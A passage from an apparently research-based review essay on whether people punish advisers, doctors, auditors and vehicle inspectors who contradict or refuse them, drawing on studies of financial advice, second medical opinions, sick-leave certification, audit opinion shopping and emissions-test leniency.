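Practitioners objected that the mystery shoppers had visited the wrong people. They argued that almost all of the advisers in the original study were bank and brokerage salespeople with the title of adviser. Few had a legal duty to put clients first, and the researchers hadn't checked their training. The objection has some force, since Schoar reports that the effects were stronger for brokers than for fiduciary advisers, who do have that duty. But most ordinary investors would have trouble telling the two apart, so a study of the advisers they encounter should include the salespeople.

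Another possible explanation is that the advisers believed their own advice. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) compared what Canadian advisers recommended with how they invested their own savings, using data on more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients at two firms between 1999 and 2013. If advisers had recommended expensive funds only for the commission, they should have avoided those funds when investing their own money.

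In the 2018 version of the paper, Linnainmaa and colleagues report that advisers invested their own money much as their clients did. Index funds made up 1.5% of the average client's holdings and 1.2% of the average adviser's. Advisers chased past winners slightly more, buying funds that ranked, on average, at the 63rd percentile for the previous year's returns, compared with the 60th for clients. Annual fund charges were 2.36% for clients and 2.43% for advisers, and both groups trailed the market by about 3% a year after costs. The advisers weren't investing this way to impress clients, who could see these accounts only if the adviser chose to reveal them. Advisers who left the industry carried on investing in the same way.

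Pay still had some influence on advice. *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), an earlier version of the paper, found that advisers moved clients into new funds when the penalty for selling the old ones expired, which earned the adviser a new commission and did nothing for the client. But differences in advisers' pay explained only 0.4% of the variation in how much clients chased returns. Adding the advisers' own return-chasing raised that to 11.2%. Linnainmaa and colleagues warn that conflicts of interest may matter more at other firms and in other countries.

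An adviser like this is candid when he tells a client to buy last year's best fund, since he has probably bought it himself. He has no unwelcome opinion to hold back, so he would not contradict clients more often even if they welcomed it.

Clients may still have helped determine which advisers stayed in business. Linnainmaa and colleagues point out that their two firms did little to screen advisers, so an adviser's survival depended on attracting and keeping enough clients. If investors who like funds with high recent returns choose advisers who share that preference, those advisers will prosper without changing their advice to please anyone. An adviser who believes in index funds might never build a client list.

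### Few people took good advice when it was free

In 2009, a German brokerage emailed and then telephoned about 8,000 randomly chosen active customers to offer them free, unbiased investment advice. Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues (2012) found in *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* that about 5% accepted.

The advice came from a computer program that improved diversification, and the brokerage waived commissions. In *Good Financial Advice*, a 2011 summary of the study, the same researchers report that the investors who accepted were more often men and tended to be older, richer, more knowledgeable about finance and longer-standing customers. Investors with the worst past results, who had the most to gain, were less likely to accept.

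Few of those who accepted did as the program recommended. Most followed none of the recommendations, and more than a third went against them by buying securities that weren't on the list or selling ones they had been advised to keep. Those who followed the advice ended up with better portfolios, and those who ignored it would have gained even more by following it.

Customers refused the offer before hearing any advice, so the low take-up can't be a reaction to being contradicted. They had also chosen a brokerage where they made their own decisions, and some may have assumed that free advice from a broker was a sales pitch. The failure to follow the advice is better evidence that customers resist contradiction. The advice called for cutting German shares from 52% of the average portfolio to 31%, which meant telling many customers that their largest bet was too large. But it also called for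 replacing about three-quarters of their holdings, and some may have given up because there were so many changes to make. Bhattacharya and colleagues consider this possibility, but note that these customers were used to trading and already turned over about 70% of their portfolios each year.

This seems to conflict with Schoar and Sun's result, where a few minutes of video changed most people's choices. But their viewers only had to pick one of six unnamed portfolios, with money they hadn't yet won. The brokerage customers had to sell shares they had chosen themselves, and so act on the idea that they had been wrong. Real clients probably listen to unwelcome advice more than their ratings suggest, but less than people did in the laboratory.

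### Do clients leave, and what would they pay?

The studies offer little evidence on whether clients leave advisers who restrain them, which would be the most direct test. Schoar and Sun's viewers had no adviser to leave, and the mystery shoppers had no accounts to move. Linnainmaa and colleagues studied clients who changed advisers, but only when the old adviser had died, retired or left the business. They excluded changes that clients started themselves, which could show whether contradiction drives people away, to isolate the adviser's influence.

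The forced changes do show how strong inertia can be. When an adviser left, 85% of clients kept an account with the firm, and 87% of those ended up with the same new adviser, usually because the firm had handed the whole client list to one person. An adviser could contradict clients like these for years without losing many, and a rival who flattered them might not win many either.

Fee-only advisers charge clients directly and take no commissions, which removes one reason to doubt an unwelcome recommendation. Schoar and Sun's viewers rated flat-fee advice half a point higher, but they weren't paying the fee and weren't asked what they would have paid, so the ratings don't show how much more the advice was worth to them in dollars.

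In the brokerage trial, only 5% of customers wanted unbiased advice when it was free, so presumably no more than 5% would have paid for it, unless charging had made the offer look more trustworthy. This rough upper limit applies to self-directed German investors in 2009. It does not cover people who already pay for advice, who might value a warning from someone they know far more than a stranger's email.

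Records like the German bank's minutes could help fill the gap. They show what each client asked for and what the adviser recommended, and a bank knows which clients later moved their money. A researcher could test whether clients who got the Jamaican bond they asked for were more or less likely to move their money than similar clients whose advisers talked them out of one.

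## How do patients treat doctors who say no, and what do they want from second opinions?

An investor whose adviser won't buy her a bond can buy it elsewhere. But a patient usually needs a doctor's agreement to get a prescription, a scan or a referral, so a doctor who disagrees with her may have to refuse her what she came for. If she leaves annoyed, it may be because she resents his opinion or because he refused her request.

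### What a refusal costs in ratings

In a study of refusals, Jerant and colleagues surveyed 1,141 adults about 1,319 visits to 56 family doctors at an academic health centre in Northern California, according to I.M. Matters' *Denial of some patient requests, but not others* (2017). Patients asked for something specific in 68% of visits, and doctors granted 85% of the 1,691 requests. The researchers expressed patients' satisfaction as a percentile, so a 20-point fall would move a visit from the 50th percentile to the 30th.

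| What the doctor refused | Difference in satisfaction, in percentile points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A new medicine (other than painkillers or antibiotics) | −20 | −30 to −11 |
| A referral | −20 | −31 to −9 |
| Pain medicine | −11 | −20 to −2 |
| A laboratory test | −9 | −18 to −1 |
| Antibiotics, a scan or another test | Not significant | |

The antibiotic result is surprising, because patients who want antibiotics for a cold seem likely to punish a refusal. An editor at the journal that published the study credited campaigns against low-value care, which have taught doctors how to turn down requests for antibiotics and scans, and argued that doctors could learn to refuse other requests equally well. If so, the penalty depends partly on how the doctor explains the refusal. But the result may only reflect a small sample. Patients asked for antibiotics in only about 8%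 of visits, or a little over 100. If doctors refused at their usual rate, about 16 patients went without, too few to reveal anything but a large effect.

Jerant and colleagues found that refusals and low ratings went together at one health centre, but their study doesn't show how much of the gap in ratings the refusals caused, or whether any patient changed doctor afterwards. The refusals weren't random, and although the researchers adjusted for patients' health, personality and worry about their health, some patients may have asked for unreasonable things or already been on bad terms with the doctor. The study also relied on patients to report refusals, and an unhappy patient may remember reluctant agreement as a refusal.

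### Two equally kind doctors

*Patient Perception of Physician Compassion* (Tanco, Rhondali and colleagues, 2015) was a randomised trial designed to separate the effect of a doctor's message from that of the doctor's manner. At a cancer centre in Houston, 100 people with advanced cancer watched two four-minute videos of an actor playing a doctor and an actress playing a patient. The patient had already had several kinds of chemotherapy and was not a good candidate for more. In one video, the doctor told her explicitly that no further treatment was available. In the other, the doctor said vaguely that she might have more treatment if her condition improved. The doctor made five empathetic statements and held the same posture in both videos. The two actors who played the doctor each recorded both scripts, so a more likeable actor couldn't explain the result.

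Patients rated the doctors' compassion on a scale from 0 (most compassionate) to 50 (least), and the median score was 15 for the optimist and 23 for the realist. More patients found the optimist trustworthy (63, against 39 for the realist) and able (73, against 50). When Tanco and colleagues asked the patients which doctor they preferred, 57 chose the optimist, 22 chose the realist and 21 had no preference.

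This penalty is broader than the one Schoar and Sun found among investors, who rated unwelcome advice lower but not the adviser who gave it. News about dying is harder to hear than advice about index funds, but dislike of bad news may not be the whole explanation, since patients also thought the realist less able. Patients who believe medicine can always offer something more could reasonably doubt a doctor who says it can't. Or patients who liked the optimist may have rated him higher on everything.

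The order of the videos mattered as much as the message. The doctor who came second had a better (lower) median score than the one who came first, 14 against 23, and patients also tended to prefer him. The researchers randomised the order, so it can't explain the optimist's advantage, but it shows how easily ratings change for reasons unrelated to the advice. Tanco and colleagues suggest that people may need to hear difficult news more than once before they can accept it. They had seen the same pattern in two earlier trials, although other researchers using videos have not always found it.

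These patients were judging strangers and had no reason to fear losing a doctor they knew. They had also heard bad news many times before, and Tanco and colleagues caution that people who were at an earlier stage of illness, or who had long trusted their doctor, might respond differently. Evidence from patients rating their own doctors is mixed. Tanco and colleagues cite a study by Weeks and others in which cancer patients who understood their prognosis less well rated their doctors' communication higher. Other research on advanced cancer has found no sign that patients who heard a prognosis rated their relationship with the doctor worse.

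### When the patient gets worse

If patients rate a realistic doctor lower because they doubt his skill, they should think better of him once he turns out to be right. Tanco, Azhar and colleagues came close to testing this in a trial they presented in 2017, *The effect of message content and clinical outcome on patients' perceptions*. They showed 128 people with advanced cancer either a more optimistic or a less optimistic doctor, then a written case with a bad outcome.

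The bad outcome made no significant difference to how compassionate either doctor seemed. It lowered patients' overall impression of both, by 0.79 points for the optimist and 1.17 for the realist, and their ratings of both doctors' professionalism. Patients who had watched the optimist also became a little less inclined to choose him for themselves or their families, by 0.29 points on each question. Having been right did not improve any of these ratings for the realist.

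This looks more like a preference than an inference, but the test was weak because the optimist had only said that more treatment might be possible if the patient improved, so her decline didn't prove him wrong. Viewers might have thought much less of a doctor who had confidently predicted a recovery. They may also think less of any doctor whose patient gets worse.

### Who asks for a second opinion, and why

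Patients spend time and sometimes money to let a second doctor challenge the first one's verdict, so second opinions are better evidence of demand than ratings. But the second doctor may criticise the first without contradicting the patient. A woman whose first doctor recommended removing a breast, for example, may hope the second disagrees.

*Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) is a non-systematic review of 60 publications on cancer patients. The share who had sought a second opinion ranged from 6.5% in one Australian survey to 42% among women with gynaecological cancers in Hong Kong. Those who had tended to be younger, female, better educated, richer and insured, although some studies found otherwise. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021), a systematic review of 33 studies across medicine, found a similar pattern,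 except that most patients who sought one were middle-aged.

In the surveys Jahanzeb reviewed, patients could give several reasons for seeking a second opinion. Depending on the survey, 49% to 81% wanted confirmation or reassurance about the diagnosis or treatment plan, 46% to 70% wanted an expert's view or "the best doctor", and 24% to 75% wanted more information. Only 10% to 24% mentioned a poor relationship with the first doctor or distrust of that doctor. Wanting confirmation can mean hoping the first doctor was right or wanting to check.

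Outside cancer care, more patients openly hope for a different answer. A review by Greenfield and colleagues cites a neurology clinic where 59% of those seeking a second opinion wanted another diagnosis or treatment. Among eye patients seeking one, 41% did so because the first doctor had told them that nothing could be done or that the outlook was poor. In a study by Annandale and Hunt, also in the review, 44% of people had sought another opinion after disagreeing with their doctors about a diagnosis, 29% after disagreeing about drugs and 53% after disagreeing about other treatments. When doctors contradict patients, there is evidently a real risk that the patients will consult someone else, though they won't necessarily leave for good.

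### How often the second doctor disagrees

Jahanzeb reports that first and second opinions differed between 5% and 69% of the time. The range is wide partly because researchers define a difference in different ways. In one study of cancer surgery that Greenfield and colleagues describe, the two doctors gave identical advice in 68% of cases, slightly different advice in 16% and seriously different advice in 16%. The rate of disagreement was therefore 32% with small differences included, or 16% without them.

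Reviewers can also get different figures from the same study by dividing by different totals. In a Dutch study of 188 lung cancer patients, the second doctors disagreed with the first on 91 points, 53 of which might have had a major effect on the patient. Greenfield and colleagues divide the 53 by the 91 disagreements and report 58%, while Jahanzeb divides it by the 188 patients and reports 28%.

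How often a second opinion produces a new diagnosis also depends on the type of illness. Burger, Westerink and Vrijsen (2020), in *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine*, followed 173 patients at a Dutch hospital. Most had fatigue, abdominal pain or other symptoms that earlier doctors hadn't explained, and 85% arrived without a diagnosis. The second doctor made a new diagnosis in only 13% of cases but started or changed a treatment in 56%, and more than a quarter of the treated patients got vitamins or iron. Burger and colleagues note that the rate of new diagnoses reaches about 60% in orthopaedic surgery.

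How often a second opinion changes the diagnosis also depends on who asks for it. In an American study of prostate biopsies, the diagnosis changed in 41% of cases when the urologist requested the review and in 25% when the patient did. Patients may be worse at spotting doubtful cases, or may seek reassurance even when the first opinion is sound.

Some doctors who give second opinions also hold back. Jahanzeb cites interviews with 26 Dutch cancer and blood specialists, who avoided mentioning small disagreements to protect relations with the referring doctor. Official records may therefore understate how often two doctors privately disagree. When the specialists agreed with a gloomy first opinion, they worried about taking away the patient's hope.

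A second opinion can change a recommendation without improving it. At a German cancer centre, 35% of first consultations had departed from medical guidelines, and second opinions improved care in 57% of cases. But among American men with early prostate cancer, the share whose urologist recommended surgery rose from 71% at first consultations to 91% at second opinions, and this included men with low-risk disease. For some of them, the first doctor's more restrained advice may have been better.

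### What patients think when nothing changes

Most patients like second opinions even when they learn nothing new. In the Australian and German surveys that Jahanzeb reviewed, between 79% and 94% found them helpful and reassuring. Burger and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which patients were generally satisfied without a new diagnosis or treatment. In their own clinic, 22% of patients who received neither reported that their symptoms had improved. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have improved without the second opinion.

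In a Dutch study of 70 people with advanced cancer who got a second opinion, 66% had expected it to differ from the first, but 89% found that it largely or completely matched. The patients felt less uncertain afterwards but no less anxious.

Much of patients' satisfaction with second opinions seems to come from the conversation with the doctor. *Analysis of motives and patient satisfaction in oncological second opinions* reports on 164 German women with breast or gynaecological cancer, who filled in questionnaires before a second opinion and two months later. The share satisfied with how doctors communicated rose from 62% to 92%. Some of that gain may not last. In a neurology study that Greenfield and colleagues cite, patients rated the second consultation higher than the first, but their overall satisfaction fell back to its starting level within two years.

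### Which doctor do patients believe, and who pays?

Greenfield and colleagues report three results on how patients respond to second opinions. In an Israeli survey, 91% of people who had sought a second opinion preferred it to the first. In Japan, 68% said they would change their treatment, at least in part, if the two doctors disagreed. At a Sydney hospital, 42% of cancer patients actually changed treatment after a second opinion.

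None of them shows whether patients follow the better doctor or the more agreeable one. People who seek a second opinion often already doubt the first, and the second doctor may be a specialist with more time. Order may also affect their choice, since Tanco and colleagues found that patients preferred whichever doctor they saw second, even on video. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to record which verdict each patient hoped for, then check whether patients were more likely to switch when the second doctor gave it. The two reviews report no study that did this.

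The studies also don't report what patients would pay. Dutch basic insurance covers second opinions, so the patient mainly gives up time. The median patient in Burger and colleagues' study arrived 97 days after last seeing the previous doctor. Elsewhere, some patients pay for second opinions themselves. Uninsured cancer patients in Australia and the United States were much less likely to get one, and in one study insured patients had twice the odds of getting one.

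In Japan, 79% of general hospital patients said they would be willing to seek a second opinion if they had cancer, but only 1.6% of more than 2.6 million cancer patients sought one. Jahanzeb suggests that consultation fees and deference to doctors may explain the gap. Some patients also fear offending their doctor, and others don't know that they can ask. In a German survey, 94% wanted the option but only 20% knew it existed. Patients may therefore value a critic even though few seek a second opinion, but a fee probably puts many of them off.

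### Reassurance or opinion shopping?

Two patients may seek a second opinion for different reasons. One is frightened of an operation and wants to be sure it is necessary, so she pays for a check that could go either way. If the second doctor agrees with the first, she goes ahead. The other is opinion shopping. He wants to be told he doesn't need the operation, and if the second doctor says he does, he will try a third. Surveys taken before the appointment can't reliably distinguish these patients, because both might tick the box for "confirmation". Their behaviour after an unwelcome second opinion is more revealing.

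Seeking a second opinion only after bad news can be rational. A patient whose doctor says that nothing can be done loses little by asking again, and might gain years of life. But if patients always accept the more hopeful verdict, fewer miss treatment they need and more get treatment that doesn't help. Suppose an operation would help 100 patients and be useless for another 100, and that every doctor independently misjudges 10% of each group. If patients see one doctor, 10 miss an operation they need and 10 have a useless one. If everyone the first doctor turns down sees a second, and has the operation if the second doctor offers it, only one patient misses out but 19 have a useless operation. The total number of mistakes is still 20. Whether patients are better off depends on how dangerous the operation is and how bad it is to miss it when they need it.

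### Shopping for a sick note

The motive for shopping around for a doctor is easier to see with sick notes. Workers in Norway can get full sick pay for up to a year, subject to an income ceiling. Employers cover the first 16 days and taxpayers cover the rest. Most absences of more than three days need a doctor's certificate. Patients can change family doctors online up to twice a year, if the new doctor has room. Most family doctors earn a yearly fee for each patient on their list, plus payments for treatment, so they have a financial reason to keep patients happy.

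Markussen and Røed (2016), in *The Market for Paid Sick Leave*, used records on 2.5 million workers between 2002 and 2010 to study how they chose doctors. They estimated each doctor's leniency by comparing the sick leave that the same workers took under different doctors. They based a doctor's reputation for leniency on the doctor's record with people other than the patient choosing. When that reputation changed so that an average worker could expect one more day of certified absence a month, patients became about 14% more likely to choose that doctor over any given rival. One day a month is roughly the difference between a strict doctor and a lenient one.

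These were actual choices, but the effect is modest. If ten doctors were equally popular and one became that much more lenient, that doctor's share of new patients would rise from 10% to about 11%. Markussen and Røed also acknowledge that some lenient doctors may sincerely believe that more patients need time off, rather than granting it to please them.

Doctors still became more lenient when they had more empty places on their lists or faced more local competition. Markussen and Røed estimate that this raised sickness absence in Norway by about 4%. They argue that the effect was limited because most doctors had more patients wanting to join than they could take.

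Kurt Brekke and others compared how often the same Norwegian family doctors certified sick leave in their own practices, where they compete for patients, and at emergency centres, where they don't. Doctors paid per treatment were 12 percentage points more likely to certify it in their own practices, and doctors on fixed salaries were 7.5 points more likely. Salaried doctors gain much less from keeping a patient, so part of the gap probably has another cause, such as knowing the patient or expecting to see her again.

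## Do companies keep auditors who report problems?

A company commissions an audit mainly for others to read, much as a Norwegian worker gets a sick note for her employer. Its managers already know the business, but shareholders, lenders and regulators can't go through the books themselves. Yet the company chooses the auditor and pays the fee. *Do publicly traded companies engage in opinion shopping* (Desai, Kidwell and colleagues, 2024) explains that American managers used to choose the auditor. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed, gave that choice to an audit committee of board members, though managers can still put pressure on the committee.

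Auditing is a good place to look at whether third-party readers can create demand for critics by offering better terms to companies with strict auditors.

### Two verdicts companies try to avoid

Managers normally prepare a company's accounts on the assumption that it will last long enough to use its assets and pay its debts. An auditor who has substantial doubt about this, and thinks the managers' plans won't solve the problem, must say so in the report, in a warning called a going-concern opinion. Auditors have some freedom to decide how much doubt is substantial, and their threshold can change. Desai and colleagues cite a study by Geiger and others in which 40% of companies that went bankrupt before Enron's collapse had received a warning, compared with 70% of those that went bankrupt afterwards.

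Since 2004, auditors of all but the smallest American public companies have also had to judge internal controls, the checks meant to catch errors and fraud in the accounts, such as a rule that two people must approve each payment. An auditor who finds a material weakness, meaning a reasonable possibility that the checks would miss a significant error, must issue an adverse internal control opinion. Auditors report less serious faults only to the managers and the audit committee, not to the public. Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, point out that auditors can honestly disagree about whether a fault is a material weakness. A company that expects an adverse opinion therefore has some chance of finding an auditor who would give it a better one.

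According to Newton and colleagues, investors react badly to a reported weakness, and lawyers can use it against managers if the accounts later turn out to be wrong. Managers may therefore want to avoid a strict auditor even if they don't resent criticism or doubt the auditor's skill.

### Strict offices grow more slowly

Companies often dismiss auditors who give them adverse opinions, but those dismissals don't show what other companies think of the auditors. Cowle and Rowe (2022), in *Don't Make Me Look Bad*, therefore studied companies that had received clean internal control opinions. They found that local audit offices grew more slowly if they had issued more adverse opinions to other clients. Colorado State University's *Auditors’ leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests* reports that these offices had 2.8% lower growth in client numbers and 4.2% lower audit fees. The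 effects are modest, but they reflect companies' actual choices and spending.

Audit offices lost more growth when the company they criticised was prominent, or when the weakness was in its overall management rather than in one part of its accounts. They recovered some of that growth when they issued fewer adverse opinions.

An adverse opinion makes the company look bad and the auditor look diligent, because the auditor has found a fault in controls that the managers are responsible for. *Don't make me look bad* (Cowle and Rowe, 2019), an early draft of the same paper, contrasts this with a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Audit offices lose local market share after their clients' restatements, but it is hard to say whether other companies think the auditor is incompetent or just don't want to be embarrassed in the same way. The companies that avoided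 strict offices most likely wanted to keep their own reports clean. They had little reason to doubt the auditors' skill, and they weren't taking revenge, since their own reports had been clean.

Another possibility is that the strict offices turned risky clients away. In the 2019 draft, the remaining clients of strict offices became less risky over time, which would happen whether risky companies avoided the offices or were turned away. But the effect was larger after an adverse opinion about a prominent company, which is easier to explain if other companies heard about the opinion and avoided the office.

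Leniency also seems to win business. In *Are auditors rewarded for low audit quality?*, Ege and Stuber (2022) used insurers' disclosures to identify cases where auditors had probably let a client adjust its estimates to turn a loss into a profit. Audit offices that did this more often later gained market share. Colorado State University's *Companies that miss earnings expectations are more likely to fire their auditors* (2023) describes research by Eric Lohwasser on companies whose earnings fell just short of analysts' forecasts. A more flexible auditor might have let managers report the extra cent per share they needed. But a company that disappoints investors may also change auditors for other reasons, such as cutting costs.

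### What happens to the partner who signs

If an adverse opinion angers a client, the audit firm can try to keep the client by replacing the partner, the senior accountant who leads the audit and answers for the report. *What Happens to Partners Who Issue Adverse Internal Control Opinions?* (Bakke, Cowle and colleagues, 2025) found that firms were significantly more likely to reassign partners who had issued an adverse opinion to any client in the previous year. These partners ended up with lower fees and less prestigious clients, and the effects lasted at least three years. The effects were stronger when the criticised client was important to the local office, and at firms outside the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which are probably more anxious about losing clients.

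Ho, in *Study Finds Negative Impact on Audit Partners*, reports figures from a 2023 working paper on the same research, which used opinions filed between 2017 and 2020. Companies whose audit partner had issued an adverse opinion were about 4.4% more likely to have a new partner within a year. These partners' total fees grew 14.7% less than other partners' fees, a shortfall of about $481,000 for a partner with an average portfolio. Among only the clients that require an internal control audit, the shortfall was about $641,000. Extra work for other public companies offset about $186,000 of that.

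Some of this might be innocent. A firm may want someone new after a serious fault comes to light, or a partner may be glad to leave a troubled client. But neither reason explains why the rest of the partner's portfolio should get worse. Bakke and colleagues also found that partners suffered no such consequences when they took over a client with an existing adverse opinion and repeated it, so the consequences seem to fall on the partner who first issues the opinion.

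Mauro Botta, once a senior manager at PwC, described this kind of pressure in a lawsuit. He alleged that the firm took him off a client at the request of the client's finance chief, and that a partner told him the firm couldn't report a material weakness because doing so would make it uncompetitive. Cowle and Rowe quote these claims from the court papers, but the claims are one man's account.

Bakke and colleagues measured how audit firms behave, which is only indirect evidence of what clients want. Firms may be trying to keep clients who would have stayed anyway, since people tend to overestimate how badly others will take criticism. Either way, partners learn that an adverse opinion hurts their careers. *When Reporting Internal Control Problems Costs Audit Partners* (Bakke and Rowe, 2026) suggests this may help explain why auditors report too few weaknesses. Reported weaknesses fell from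 629 in the first year of the new rules to 141 in 2011, according to figures that Newton and colleagues cite, although companies' controls had also improved.

### How to detect opinion shopping

Early American studies checked whether companies that changed auditors after a bad opinion got a better one the next time. The companies generally didn't, and researchers concluded that opinion shopping didn't work. But a company in trouble is usually still in trouble a year after changing auditors. To know whether the change helped, a researcher would have to compare the new opinion with the one the old auditor would have written, which nobody can observe.

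Clive Lennox, an accounting researcher, used British data to develop a method for estimating this, then applied it to the United States in Lennox (2002), *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*. He built a statistical model of which companies receive an unfavourable opinion, including companies that kept their auditors. The model used each company's previous opinion, size and finances, and whether it had a new auditor. It also allowed the effect of a new auditor to vary between companies.

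Lennox then used the model to calculate every company's chance of an unfavourable opinion, both if it stayed with its auditor and if it switched. He tested whether companies were more likely to dismiss their auditors when switching lowered that chance. The figures below are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Company | Chance of a bad opinion if it stays | Chance if it switches | What it does | Fits opinion shopping? |
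|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 42% | Switches | Yes |
| B | 5% | 7% | Stays | Yes |
| C | 60% | 42% | Stays | No |
| D | 5% | 7% | Switches | No |

Company B may have considered leaving its auditor and decided that staying was safer. The early studies ignored companies like this one. But B may also have stayed out of habit, as most companies do. One company's choice proves nothing, so researchers using this method look for a pattern across thousands of companies.

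### What the method has found

Lennox found that British companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite choices about whether to keep their auditors. He had reason to expect less shopping for favourable opinions in the United States, where companies must promptly disclose a change of auditor, along with any recent disagreements or unfavourable opinions. British companies at the time didn't have to notify the stock exchange of a change.

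He found it there too. His data for 1996 to 1998 covered 828 dismissals and 18,445 cases where a company kept its auditor. New auditors were harsher than existing ones on companies whose last opinion had been clean, but more lenient on companies whose last opinion had been unfavourable. Companies with a bad opinion therefore stood to gain by changing auditors, and dismissals followed that pattern.

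Lennox attributed 142 of the dismissals (17%) to opinion shopping. Switching auditors cut the predicted chance of an unfavourable opinion by an average of 18 percentage points in these cases and raised it by nearly two points in the others. The early studies had averaged the two groups together, which hid the drop in the first group.

The 17% is a rough estimate. Lennox counted every dismissal that improved the company's predicted odds, even if the company left to save money, which was the most common reason among the companies that gave one. The method also has trouble distinguishing shopping from anger, because a bad opinion the year before is a large part of what makes switching look attractive. The 142 dismissals are less than 1% of all the decisions in the sample, though this leaves out companies that got a better opinion by threatening to leave.

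The timing of the dismissals supports Lennox's interpretation. The dismissals he attributed to shopping came an average of 49 days before the end of the company's financial year, compared with 105 days for the rest, and audit committees approved fewer of them. By waiting, a company can be surer of what its auditor will write, and a late replacement has less time to find problems.

Newton and colleagues applied the method to internal control opinions between 2005 and 2011, using 11,361 annual decisions by clients of the Big Four. They found signs of successful opinion shopping, mainly in competitive local markets, such as cities where a rival audit office was about as large as the one the company used. A threat to leave is more convincing when another capable office is nearby. Norwegian doctors likewise granted more sick leave when they had more competition. The evidence was weaker for companies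 that stayed within the Big Four. Among companies that dismissed their auditor in the second half of the year, 54% moved to a smaller firm, compared with 33% of those that did it earlier in the year.

Some of the resulting clean opinions were probably wrong. Newton and colleagues looked separately at 1,124 cases in which nobody reported a material weakness at the time, but the company later had to correct errors in its accounts. They found signs of shopping among these companies too. But shopping was no more common after 2008 than before, so it doesn't explain why the number of reported weaknesses fell.

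Researchers disagree about whether companies still shop for a new auditor after a going-concern opinion. Newton and colleagues found that they did before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act but not afterwards. They suggest that going-concern opinions are easier to predict than findings of faulty controls, since outsiders can usually see a failing company's losses and missed debt payments but can rarely see faulty controls. Desai and colleagues studied financially distressed American companies from 2004 to 2015 and found that those with going-concern opinions successfully shopped for clean ones. The different samples may explain the different results. Newton and colleagues studied only clients of the largest audit firms, and only 91 of their cases involved a company that had received a going-concern opinion the year before. Desai and colleagues included companies with auditors of every size, and found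 more shopping among those that switched to firms outside the Big Four.

### Some companies want a better-informed verdict

A more favourable opinion can also be a more accurate one. Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* describes a study by Feng Chen, Jere Francis and Yu Hou of companies that moved between offices of the same audit firm from 2000 to 2015. These companies got more favourable going-concern opinions, but they tended to move to larger offices with relevant expertise, and the researchers concluded that most wanted an auditor who understood their business. Hou gives the example of a financial company in Alberta that appointed an auditor in Toronto, Canada's financial centre. Going-concern opinions suit this kind of study because researchers can check whether the company went bankrupt within a year.

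A company that changes offices within the same audit firm may be seeking more expertise. The firm still has its reputation to protect and little reason to undercut its own office. The finding may not apply to a company that leaves a large firm for a small one two months before its financial year ends.

Ettredge and others, cited by Newton and colleagues, found that companies that had received an adverse opinion were more likely than others to dismiss their auditors, but tended to replace them with better ones. They may have wanted to fix the problem, or to show investors that they were fixing it. Newton and colleagues accept this as a description of the average company, but a minority could still be looking for a more lenient auditor.

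Investors seem to punish shopping for a friendlier auditor when they can see it. Lennox cites a study in which share prices fell when a company changed auditors and disclosed a disagreement with the old one. In their draft, Cowle and Rowe cite research in which investors reacted well when a company moved to one of the largest audit firms and badly when it left one. This may partly explain why only about 5% of companies change auditors each year, although changing is also expensive.

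So third-party readers create some demand for strict auditors, but only as far as they can tell which auditors are strict. They can see when a company fires its auditor after a disagreement, but they can't easily tell when a company choosing its first auditor has passed over the strictest local office. Moves between offices of the same audit firm are also hard to notice because companies don't have to announce them, and Hou thinks regulators should consider requiring them to.

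### Drivers whose cars fail inspection

Audits are complicated, and auditors rarely lose a client over a single verdict. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied a much simpler verdict, whether a car passes its emissions test. They obtained the results of 28 million tests at 11,423 private garages and other facilities in New York State from 2007 to 2010. As with an audit, the law requires the test to protect other people, in this case those who breathe the fumes, but the car's owner chooses and pays the inspector. The state fixes the price, so garages can't compete by charging less.

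A garage could gain from failing a car, because the owner may pay for repairs on the spot, but it usually has more to gain from keeping the customer. Bennett and colleagues give the example of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, whose service and repairs cost an estimated $2,200 a year.

Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. Some may have sold or scrapped the car instead of going elsewhere. But garages with more rivals nearby were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed, which scrapping wouldn't explain.

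Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars fail on average, so each additional garage led to passes for roughly one in 80 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival seems to have had about three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising until there were about six rivals. Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition accounted for at least 39,000 passes over the four years.

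Cars near clusters of garages might be cleaner, although Bennett and colleagues adjusted for model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Other comparisons suggest that garages facing more competition were more lenient. Competition made no difference at facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and so had no customers to lose. It had almost no effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. It also had little effect on cars built from 2001 onwards, for which stricter rules made it harder to fake a pass by erasing fault codes from the car's computer.

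New garages responded most to competition. With no rivals nearby, they were stricter than established garages, and their pass rate was about one percentage point lower. But each additional rival raised their pass rate by about 0.3 percentage points, roughly four times as much as it did for established garages. A new garage has few loyal customers, and because prices are fixed, a reputation for passing cars is one of the few ways to attract more.

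Drivers have even less reason to value a strict vehicle inspector than companies have to value a strict auditor. A company with a trusted auditor may be able to borrow more cheaply, but nobody offers a driver better terms because her certificate came from a strict garage. She needs a pass to keep the car on the road, so she may leave a garage that failed her even if she agrees with the result.

Bennett and colleagues caution that they can't prove competition caused the leniency, because garages choose where to open. The audit studies have a similar limitation, because companies choose their auditors. A cleaner test would change who picks and pays the inspector, as researchers did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

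## Do managers hire consultants to challenge them or to back them?

Managers mostly hire consultants by choice, whereas drivers have to get their cars inspected and public companies have to get their accounts audited. A manager who is thinking of closing a factory may hire consultants because they know what it costs to move production and she doesn't. She may want them to look for flaws in her plan before she commits to it. Or she may have already decided, and want a well-known firm's name on the proposal when it goes to the board.

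In the first case the manager is buying knowledge, in the second a challenge and in the third backing. The fee may be the same each time, and one project can supply all three, so to tell which she wanted, a researcher has to look at when she hires the consultants and what she does with their report.

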